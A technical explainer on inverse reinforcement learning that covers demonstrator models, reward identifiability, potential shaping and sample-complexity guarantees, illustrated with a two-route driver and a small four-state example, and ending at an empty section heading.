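# How well inverse reinforcement learning recovers reward functions in practice, compared with its theoretical guarantees

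## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The agent can be a person driving a car, an animal, a robot or another program. The methods express its aim as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and they model the agent as seeking a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes IRL as the same problem with inputs and outputs reversed, so that behaviour is the input and a reward function is the output. Both theorems and experiments address whether that reward function is the right one.

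Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing partly because people can often do a task without being able to specify a reward function for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs speed against a safe following distance, keeps clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could write down how much weight each of these should get, and they reported that engineers often adjust rewards by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrations are easier to obtain. Car makers, for example, can learn from their customers' driving (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

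### The forward problem

IRL, like reinforcement learning, describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a discount factor and usually a rule for where the agent starts. For a driver, the state might be the car's position and the surrounding traffic, and an action might be braking or changing lane. The transition probability $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each step.

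A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is its discounted total reward:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

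The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The Q-value of an action is the expected return for an agent that takes this action first and follows the policy afterwards. Under the best possible policy the Q-values, written $Q^*$, satisfy a recursion:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

A policy is optimal if it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. When several actions tie, any mixture of them is optimal too.

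### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as finding the missing reward function of a Markov decision process, given the rest of the process and a record of behaviour that is optimal for that function. They gave algorithms for the case where the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, and another for what they called the more realistic case, where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

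When the whole policy is known, the requirement becomes a set of linear inequalities, which Jordan Alexander restates in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Suppose reward depends only on the state, so that a vector $R$ can list it, and label the observed action in every state $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

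$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0$$

in every component. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ lists the value of each state for a demonstrator who carries on as observed. The first bracket then compares where the observed action leads, on average, with where the alternative would have led. A reward function passes if no single deviation leads anywhere better.

Many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added tie-breaking rules. They preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the next-best action, and they penalised large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. These rules are heuristics for choosing a sensible reward function, and nothing in the observed behaviour supports them.

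### Three models of the demonstrator

Observers see a demonstrator's actions but not its rewards, so every IRL algorithm needs an assumption, called the behavioural model, about how the demonstrator's reward function produces its policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three behavioural models as standard. Most IRL algorithms use one of them, though people's behaviour departs from all three.

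Ng and Russell made the simplest assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions, that it always takes one with the highest $Q^*$. Under this assumption, a single suboptimal action is enough to rule out the true reward function.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for slips. The demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

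The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its behaviour approaches optimality. When $\beta$ is positive, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rarer than mistakes that lose little. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a model of this kind to compute a probability for every candidate reward function instead of a single best guess.

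Under the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator pursues a different objective from the start. It trades reward against keeping its choices as random as possible, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G + \alpha\left(H_0 + \gamma H_1 + \gamma^2 H_2 + \cdots\right)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the return defined above, $H_t$ is the entropy of the action probabilities at step $t$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ is the weight on randomness. The resulting policy again has an exponential form, with "soft" Q-values in place of $Q^*$:

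$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right]$$

The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy formulas look similar but can imply different rewards for the same behaviour. Suppose a left turn leads to one parking space worth 1, and a right turn leads to a fork with two parking spaces, each worth 1, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 1 and no discounting. A Boltzmann-rational driver values each turn as if every later choice will be perfect, so the turns are equal and the driver takes each half the time. A maximum causal entropy driver adds $\ln 2$ to the value of the right turn because of the choice at the fork, and turns right two times in three. An observer who sees a driver turn right two times in three would therefore infer from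 the Boltzmann model that the spaces on the right are worth 0.69 more than the one on the left, but from the maximum causal entropy model that all three are worth the same.

Skalse and Abate defend treating randomness as rewarding to people, as a rough picture of limited rationality. Someone choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes may sensibly take the direct one, because a mistake there would matter less. The entropy is called "causal" because each action's entropy depends only on what the demonstrator could know when acting. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories would also include the environment's randomness, so a demonstrator maximising it would favour actions with random outcomes for their own sake. They described the causal version in 2022 as the most popular formulation of IRL, and it is still in use. *Maximum Entropy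 Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

### A driver with two routes

Consider a driver who makes the same journey many times, taking route A on 73% of trips and route B on the rest. Each trip is a single choice, so the Q-value of a route is simply its reward. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by the other gives

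$$\frac{0.73}{0.27} = \exp\left(\beta (R_A - R_B)\right), \qquad \beta (R_A - R_B) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

The trips reveal only that product. Adding 50 to both rewards would leave the split unchanged, because the common amount cancels. The same is true of McFadden's choice model, a statistical model economists use to describe how people choose among alternatives. According to Stata's documentation, "only relative differences among the utilities" matter in that model.

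The driver's choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward difference, so the difference can't be recovered without knowing $\beta$. If reward is measured in minutes of travel time, a $\beta$ of 0.1 per minute means route A is ten minutes better and the driver is careless, while a $\beta$ of 10 per minute means route A is six seconds better and the driver is very discerning. Both drivers take route A on 73% of trips. To tell them apart, an observer needs a second observation that involves a known quantity. For instance, if a two-euro toll on route A made the driver choose each route equally often, A's advantage would be worth two euros to this driver, whatever the value of $\beta$.

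Under the optimality model, the same trips imply a reward difference of zero and the 73% is arbitrary, because an optimal driver mixes two routes only when their rewards are equal. For a single choice with no later steps, the maximum causal entropy model matches the Boltzmann model, with $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$.

### The basic loop

Two routes need only a logarithm. In a task with thousands of states and long chains of decisions, the observer has no such formula, and most algorithms work by successive correction:

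1. Start from some guess at the reward function.
2. Compute the policy that the behavioural model implies for that guess.
3. Compare the behaviour of this policy with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the reward function to narrow the gap, and return to step 2.

The comparison usually runs through features, which are measurable properties of a step such as minutes spent, tolls paid or lane changes made. The observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R = w \cdot \phi$, and looks for the weights $w$. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$, and $\mu_E$ the same totals for the demonstrator. In the maximum causal entropy algorithm that Gleave and Toyer set out, each round changes the weights by

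$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\left(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_w)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\pi_w$ is the policy computed from the current weights. A feature that the demonstrator collects more often than the computed policy does gains weight, and one that it collects less often loses weight. For rewards of this form, Gleave and Toyer show that the same update climbs towards the weights under which the demonstrations are most probable. The probability version also works with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

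We can test this on the two-route driver, with $\beta$ fixed at 1, "took route A" as the only feature, and a step size of 4. A starting weight of 0 implies a 50% chance of route A. The demonstrations take route A 73% of the time, a difference of 0.23, so the first update raises the weight to 4 × 0.23 = 0.92, which implies a 71.5% chance. The second update raises the weight to 0.98 and the chance to 72.7%, and the weight eventually settles at the logarithm computed above.

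Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm has the same structure but adjusts the weights differently. It keeps a list of every policy computed so far and picks the weights under which the expert beats all of them by the largest margin. Then it computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until the largest possible margin is small.

Step 2 takes the most computation, because each pass involves solving a reinforcement learning problem, exactly or approximately. It also requires either the transition probabilities or a simulator to sample from.

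### Copying behaviour and learning what someone wants

Ng and Russell named two purposes for IRL: learning skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding the reward function that a natural system optimises. Ramachandran and Amir likewise distinguished learning a policy from learning rewards for their own sake. A reward function can be good enough to produce skilled behaviour even if it is badly wrong as an account of what the system optimises.

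For imitation, any reward function that leads to the right behaviour will do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), described the task in this spirit, as recovering a utility function whose near-optimal policy closely mimics the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that imitation can succeed without the true reward. If the demonstrator's reward is $w^* \cdot \phi$ for some unknown weights of length at most 1, then the value of a policy is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. A policy whose feature totals lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's therefore satisfies

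$$\left|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E\right| \leq \lVert w^* \rVert\, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

The bound holds for every permitted $w^*$ at once, so the learner performs about as well as the expert without knowing the true weights. Abbeel and Ng stated that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function. Successful imitation is also weak evidence about the reward, because a policy that matches the expert under every candidate reward gives no reason to prefer one candidate to another.

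Imitation does not require a reward function. Behaviour cloning copies a demonstrator's actions through supervised learning. Abbeel and Ng tested a simple version for comparison on a 128 by 128 grid. It repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert act, and moved at random everywhere else. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list simplicity as the advantage of cloning and poor robustness as its drawback, and attribute the poor robustness partly to the limited range of training states.

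The usual argument for inferring a reward anyway is that it should remain useful after changes that make a copied policy useless. Abbeel and Ng described all of reinforcement learning as resting on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the two-route example, suppose roadworks add fifteen minutes to route A. A cloned policy that has learned only the old split still takes A on 73% of trips. A reward function with a weight on minutes predicts that the driver will shift toward route B, and how large the shift will be. But a reward function that only assigns one number to "A" and another to "B" does no better than the clone, because it doesn't include travel time. The advantage over cloning therefore depends on having features that capture the driver's reasons, and in the methods described here people chose those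 features in advance.

The second purpose, finding out what the demonstrator wants, is more ambitious. In its most general form, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), IRL could learn representations of human preferences from raw observations of human behaviour. For this use, Skalse and Abate hold that the inferred preferences must capture the demonstrator's true intentions as faithfully as possible, which they do not require for imitation. An imitator can set $\beta$ to 1 and reproduce the driver's 73% exactly, but a road planner deciding whether to widen route B needs to know whether A's advantage is six seconds or ten minutes, and the record of trips is the same in both cases.

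## What do the theorems guarantee, and under which conditions?

The driver's trips in the two-route example show how often the driver takes each road, but not how much better one road is than the other. In tasks with many states and steps, behaviour determines even less of the reward function. Researchers have worked out exactly how much an observer could learn from unlimited data, and how quickly learning from limited data approaches that limit. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, either uniquely or up to a class of equivalent functions.

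### Potential shaping

Take any reward function $R$ and give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Then change the reward for each step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent now receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays back the potential of each state it leaves. The payment comes one step after the receipt, so discounting makes the two amounts equal and they cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains in the return:

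$$G' = G + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

Potential shaping is a change to the reward that shifts the return of every trajectory from the same start by the same amount, so the best behaviour is still the best. This holds whatever the transition probabilities are, a result that Skalse and Abate credit to Ng and colleagues in 1999.

A shaped reward can be misleading, as in this example with four states: A, L, R and E. From A, the action "left" leads to L with a reward of 1, and "right" leads to R with a reward of 0. Both L and R then lead to the end state E with no further reward. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, R has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero.

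| Path | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, L, E | 1, then 0 | 1 | 1, then 0 | 1 |
| A, R, E | 0, then 0 | 0 | 9, then −10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |

An optimal agent goes left under either reward function, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ goes left 73% of the time under either. An observer who inferred the shaped function would therefore predict both agents perfectly. But anyone who took that function to describe what the agent values would conclude that it strongly wants to enter R and strongly wants to avoid leaving, even though R has no value to the agent.

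In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is also potential shaping, with the same potential in every state.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate characterise the remaining ambiguity for all three standard behavioural models. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy demonstrators, they prove that two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to L or R with equal probability, we can't tell from the demonstrator's behaviour whether both outcomes have a reward of 1, or L has a reward of 6 and R has −4. Transitions that never happen can have any reward.

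Both results assume that the observer knows $\beta$ or $\alpha$. Otherwise, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, as it was for the driver.

This ambiguity does no harm when the learned reward is used only to compare policies in the same environment. Skalse and Abate also prove that potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number are exactly the changes that preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. With unlimited data from a demonstrator who behaves as the model assumes, an observer therefore learns which of any two policies the demonstrator's reward favours, including policies nobody has followed. Their STARC distance, which measures how differently two reward functions rank policies, is zero between the learned and true rewards. The guarantee no longer holds if someone uses the learned reward with different transition probabilities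 or a different discount factor, or if the demonstrator departs from the model in anything but the value of $\beta$ or $\alpha$.

An optimal demonstrator reveals much less. For any choice of state values, an observer can set the rewards so that the observed actions achieve those values and all others fall short. In the four-state world, if the demonstrator always goes left, the reward for going right could be 0.99 or −1,000. If A had another exit, M, the demonstrator's behaviour would not show whether M or R was worse. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to determine the ranking of policies only in a task with one state and two actions. Even recovering the set of optimal policies requires a demonstrator who takes each optimal action at least some of the time. If left and right are equally good but the demonstrator always goes left, an observer cannot tell that right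 is also optimal.

If a demonstrator takes a bad action rarely and a terrible one almost never, an observer can infer from the frequencies how much worse the terrible one is. But this inference uses the behavioural model to convert frequencies into rewards, so it is only as reliable as that model. An observer of an optimal agent learns less about the rewards but needs fewer assumptions about how errors arise.

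### One free number for every state

For maximum causal entropy demonstrators, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an explicit formula for every compatible reward. They consider rewards that depend on the state and action but not on the next state. Pick any function $v(s)$ at all. Exactly one reward function then makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

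$$R(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

An observer who knows the policy perfectly can still choose the value of every state freely. For example, with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy also has 400 entries, but the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so only 300 of them are independent. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward function, one for each state.

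Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives $R(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$. This reward is higher for actions the demonstrator takes more often, and it can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. It contains no information beyond the policy itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to behaviour cloning. An IRL algorithm with no restriction on the reward function can therefore fit the data perfectly and return a reward that only restates the cloned policy.

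According to Cao and colleagues, the fundamental difficulty is separating immediate rewards from future ones. A demonstrator may go left because the step itself is rewarding or because of where it leads, and both explanations predict the same choice. To tell them apart, an observer has to change how heavily the demonstrator discounts future rewards or change where each action leads.

### Watching the same demonstrator in a second task

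Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to an added constant.

The four-state world shows why a second discount factor helps. If the demonstrator's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the two returns under the original reward are still 1 and 0, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ still goes left 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, going right now returns 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the demonstrator would go right 95% of the time. Observing the demonstrator's behaviour at the lower discount factor therefore rules out the shaped function. People can't change their discount factor on request, but an experimenter can imitate a lower one by ending the task at random. If the task stops with probability 4/9 after each step, a discount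 factor of 0.9 acts like 0.5, because an agent with the shaped reward would often collect the 9 and have the task end before it lost the 10.

Changing the dynamics can also distinguish the shaped reward from the original. Suppose the experimenter reroutes "right" so that it leads from A straight to E. If the shaped reward gives 9 for the action "right", an agent with that reward can now collect the 9 and avoid the later penalty, so it would almost always go right. The demonstrator, who has the original reward, behaves as before.

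The result of this test depends on whether the reward is tied to the action or to the state it leads to. Suppose the shaped reward instead pays 9 for arriving in R. The rerouted step no longer arrives there, so its shaped reward is 0 and both functions again predict the same behaviour. Potential shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities, so if rewards may depend on the next state, changing the dynamics cannot reveal the shaping while the discount factor stays fixed. The theorem of Cao and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action and stays the same across environments. That assumption doesn't hold for every demonstrator. For example, a driver who turns right to reach the beach no longer wants to turn right after the beach road closes.

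How different do two tasks have to be? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown state values, $v^1$ or $v^2$. Both formulas describe the same reward, so setting them equal removes the reward and leaves linear equations in the state values. With $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns, and one degree of freedom always remains because of the added constant. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant if and only if

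$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

where $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in task $i$. The rank is the number of independent equations. When only the discount factor differs, the condition becomes simpler: the differences between the transition matrices of the available actions, stacked on top of each other, must have rank $|S|-1$. Roughly, the agent's choices must steer it among most of the states.

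The four-state world fails this test because choices matter only in A, so the rank is 1 and the condition requires 3. The second discount factor ruled out the particular shaped reward in the example, but an observer could still add 5 to the rewards for leaving L and for leaving R. Every path passes through exactly one of these states, so no discount factor would reveal the change.

A single task can be enough if the observer knows more about the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues give conditions for identifying a reward that depends only on the state, and for one that stays the same throughout a task of fixed length, extending 2021 results by Kim and colleagues. A fixed length helps for much the same reason as a second discount factor, because the demonstrator faces the same rewards with less time left at each step. Rolland and colleagues show that describing the reward with a few features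 also helps, since the observer then has only a few weights to find. If no combination of the features adds up to a constant, their conditions can determine the added constant as well.

Recovering the reward function is easier still if the observer can design the tasks. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who watches the same agent in a series of mazes and chooses the layout of each. They set aside ambiguities that no experiment can remove, such as rescaling, and ask how to separate reward functions that could not be distinguished in a single maze. An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a small number of them. When the choice of environments is limited, a simple greedy rule for picking the next one extracts nearly as much information as possible.

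Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even up to a constant, if the task includes a variable that depends only on its own past. The agent can't influence such variables, which include the weather, share prices and customer demand. An agent who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it behave alike, because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity does no harm as long as nobody can control the weather. But most real tasks contain variables of this kind, so complete identification is rarely a realistic goal outside a laboratory.

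The condition is also hard to check in practice, because observers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors in these estimates can change a matrix's rank, and they offer a separate condition for approximate matrices.

### Estimating every compatible reward

With limited data, an observer knows neither the policy nor the environment exactly. One response is to estimate the set of all compatible reward functions, called the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies this problem for optimal demonstrators in tasks that last a fixed number of steps, $H$, without discounting. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. A reward function belongs to the feasible set if no action, in any state at any step,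 would give a higher expected return than following the demonstrator's policy.

Every member of the set has the form

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi_h(a \mid s)=0\}$$

where $p_h$ gives the transition probabilities at step $h$. The first two terms are a freely chosen set of state values, much as in the formula of Cao and colleagues. The last is a penalty $A_h$, zero or more, on actions that the demonstrator never takes. The probability of an action doesn't appear, only whether the demonstrator ever takes it.

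Metelli and colleagues then define success with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) requirement. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ must lie within $\epsilon$ of the true set $\mathcal R$:

$$\Pr\left(\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R}) \leq \epsilon\right) \geq 1-\delta$$

The Hausdorff distance $\mathcal H$ between the estimated set of rewards and the set of compatible rewards is at most $\epsilon$ when every reward function in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by no more than about $\epsilon$ in any state, action and step. The estimated set must therefore contain a close match for every compatible reward and exclude rewards that are far from compatible.

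The authors prove that some tasks are hard for every possible algorithm. If $\delta \leq 1/32$, and the task has at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, then in the worst case the expected number of samples is at least

$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac12\log\frac1\delta + \frac15S\right)$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The proof constructs a state with $A$ actions. All but one are equally likely to lead to a good or a bad outcome, and the remaining one leads to the good outcome slightly more often. The demonstrator never takes that action. A reward compatible with this behavior must offset the action's advantage, so the learner has to find out which action it is. As with a biased coin, the number of samples needed to detect the bias is inversely proportional to its square. In a long task even a small bias matters, because its effects accumulate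 over the remaining steps. Repeating the construction across states and steps produces the factor $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$. The extra $S$ in the bracket comes from a harder construction, in which each action slightly changes the probabilities of many next states at once.

For a modest task with 20 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, an accuracy of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.03$, the usual shorthand for the lower bound, $H^3SA/\epsilon^2 \times (\log(1/\delta)+S)$, comes to about 3 × 10¹⁰, but it ignores constant factors. With the theorem's constants, the lower bound is about 7 million samples, or about 700,000 if the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

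Metelli and colleagues also show that a simple algorithm, which samples every state, action and step equally often, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For the modest task, the explicit formula guarantees success after about 3 trillion samples. The true worst-case requirement could lie anywhere between 7 million and 3 trillion. The theorem shows how difficulty grows, for instance that halving $\epsilon$ roughly quadruples the data needed, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how much data to collect.

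These figures are not directly comparable with the handful of demonstrations that benchmarks supply. Each sample is one query to a generative model, a simulator that returns the next state for any state, action and time step. The learner can also query the demonstrator's action in that state. In the main theorem, however, the learner is given the demonstrator's policy, so all the millions of queries go into learning the environment. In a simulated benchmark, algorithms can usually query the environment freely, and expert behaviour is the scarce resource. A demonstration also covers a whole trajectory rather than a single step, and includes only states that the expert visits. The bound applies to the worst possible task and to recovering the entire feasible set of reward functions, while a benchmark algorithm looks for one reward function that works in one task.

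### Restrictions that make estimates unstable

Without further restrictions, small errors about the environment cause only small errors in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues show that this can fail under common restrictions, such as requiring rewards to depend only on the state.

The counterexample needs only two outcomes. The demonstrator's action is very slightly more likely than the alternative to reach the first outcome, so if the reward depends only on the state, the first outcome must be worth at least as much as the second. If a small sampling error makes the action look slightly less likely to reach the first outcome, the inequality reverses. The distance between the estimated and true reward sets is then at least 1, half the full range of rewards, however small the error. Similar jumps occur if the reward must stay the same over time, or if the demonstrator's action must beat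 all others by a minimum margin.

Some assumptions that reduce ambiguity with unlimited data also make estimates fragile with limited data. For example, a state-only reward may be identifiable in principle, but the reward an observer infers can depend on small differences in where actions lead.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that rewards depend only on the state and that some reward function makes the demonstrator's policy strictly better than every deviation by a known minimum margin. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, on the order of $n^2\log(nk)$ samples are then enough to find, with high probability, a reward function that makes the observed policy optimal in the true environment. The number of samples also grows with the inverse square of the margin, and no finite number is enough if the margin is zero.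 Even when the method succeeds, it returns only one compatible reward function, which may be far from the true one.

### Rates that count demonstrations

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the amount of data by the number $n$ of demonstrated trajectories, as a practitioner would. They assume that the learner can access the environment, that the demonstrator's $\alpha$ is fixed and known, and that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. They prove that the gap between the learned and best-fitting rewards, as measured by the fitting objective, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as does the squared error in the weights. Earlier results for IRL had bounded this gap at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when the environment has no randomness and the demonstrator fits the model, no method can improve on the $1/n$ rate for the weights, except for logarithmic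 factors.

The error they bound gives most importance to changes in the weights that would visibly alter behaviour and little to changes that would barely show, unlike an ordinary distance between weights. If the two-route driver takes route A on 73% of trips, 100 trips give an estimate of about 1 for the scaled reward difference, with a standard error of about 0.23, which is accurate enough to be useful. If the driver instead chooses route A on 99.9% of trips, the true difference is 6.9, and there is a 90% chance that all 100 trips use route A. The best-fitting reward difference is then infinite unless the observer imposes a limit. The fitted model would still predict the driver's behaviour almost exactly, but its estimate of how strongly the driver prefers route A would be useless.

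The theorem rules out this case by assuming identifiability, meaning that every possible change in the weights has some effect on behaviour. The weaker the effect, the more demonstrations are needed before the guarantee applies. The bounds also hold for demonstrators who don't fit the model, but the estimate then converges to whichever weights imitate the demonstrator best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their results are purely theoretical and that experiments are still needed.

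In the same analysis, behaviour cloning achieves a $1/n$ rate similar to IRL's when a simple formula describes the policy. The results favour IRL when the reward is simple but the policy isn't, and cloning when the policy is simple and no candidate reward produces it.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) removes the ambiguity by defining a canonical reward, the compatible function with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. For the two-route driver with $\alpha = 1$, who repeatedly faces the same choice, the canonical reward is 0.27 for route A and −0.73 for route B, whether the true rewards are 1 and 0 or 51 and 50. The method first estimates the policy from a single long record of behaviour and then computes the canonical reward from that estimate.

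Belomestny and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the error in estimating rewards over continuous states, and the two bounds shrink at the same rate. If the soft Q-values are smooth to degree $b$ and a state consists of $d$ numbers, the squared error falls roughly as $N^{-2b/(2b+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of observed steps. With $b = 2$, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data when a state has two numbers, and a million times as much when it has 20. The faster rate of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour depends on strong assumptions about the form of the reward, such as a short list of features. Belomestny and colleagues also state that their procedure selects one member of the class of compatible rewards, so more data bring the estimate closer to this canonical reward, which may not be the demonstrator's own.

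Ambiguity is worse if the demonstrator's aims can change over time, because every state then has a free value at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, narrow the choice by preferring simple explanations. One of their methods looks for the compatible reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each stretch of time for as long as a single unchanging reward can explain it, then marks a change and starts a new stretch. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. Another method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, which is harder to solve exactly, so they use an approximation. If a demonstrator's aims really do change often, both methods would give too simple an account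 of them.

### Matching performance without the true reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that an imitator who matches the demonstrator's feature totals also matches its performance, whatever the true reward weights are. The ambiguity about the reward that complicates all the other results therefore does not affect this one.

This also makes the data requirement easier to meet. The learner only needs to estimate the demonstrator's average feature totals. Suppose there are $k$ features, each between 0 and 1 at every step. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

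$$m \geq \frac{k}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. With 10 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.03$ and $\epsilon = 1$, where each feature's total can be as high as 10, this comes to about 3,300 demonstrations. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. A task with a billion states needs no more demonstrations than one with a hundred, provided that the true reward really is a weighted sum of those 10 features.

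None of this constrains the weights themselves. Suppose every toll road in the driver's region is a motorway and every motorway charges a toll. The features "motorway" and "toll" then always occur together, so an imitator that matches one total matches the other. The driver might like motorways and dislike tolls, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, or might be indifferent to motorways and slightly enjoy paying tolls, with weights of 0 and 0.2. The imitator does equally well in both cases, and 3,300 more demonstrations would not show which is true. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition fails here, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on behaviour. They too find that performance is easier to guarantee than the reward. If the reward used for testing belongs to the assumed class, they can bound the performance gap without requiring the imitator to reproduce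 the demonstrator's full distribution of trajectories.

### The guarantees compared

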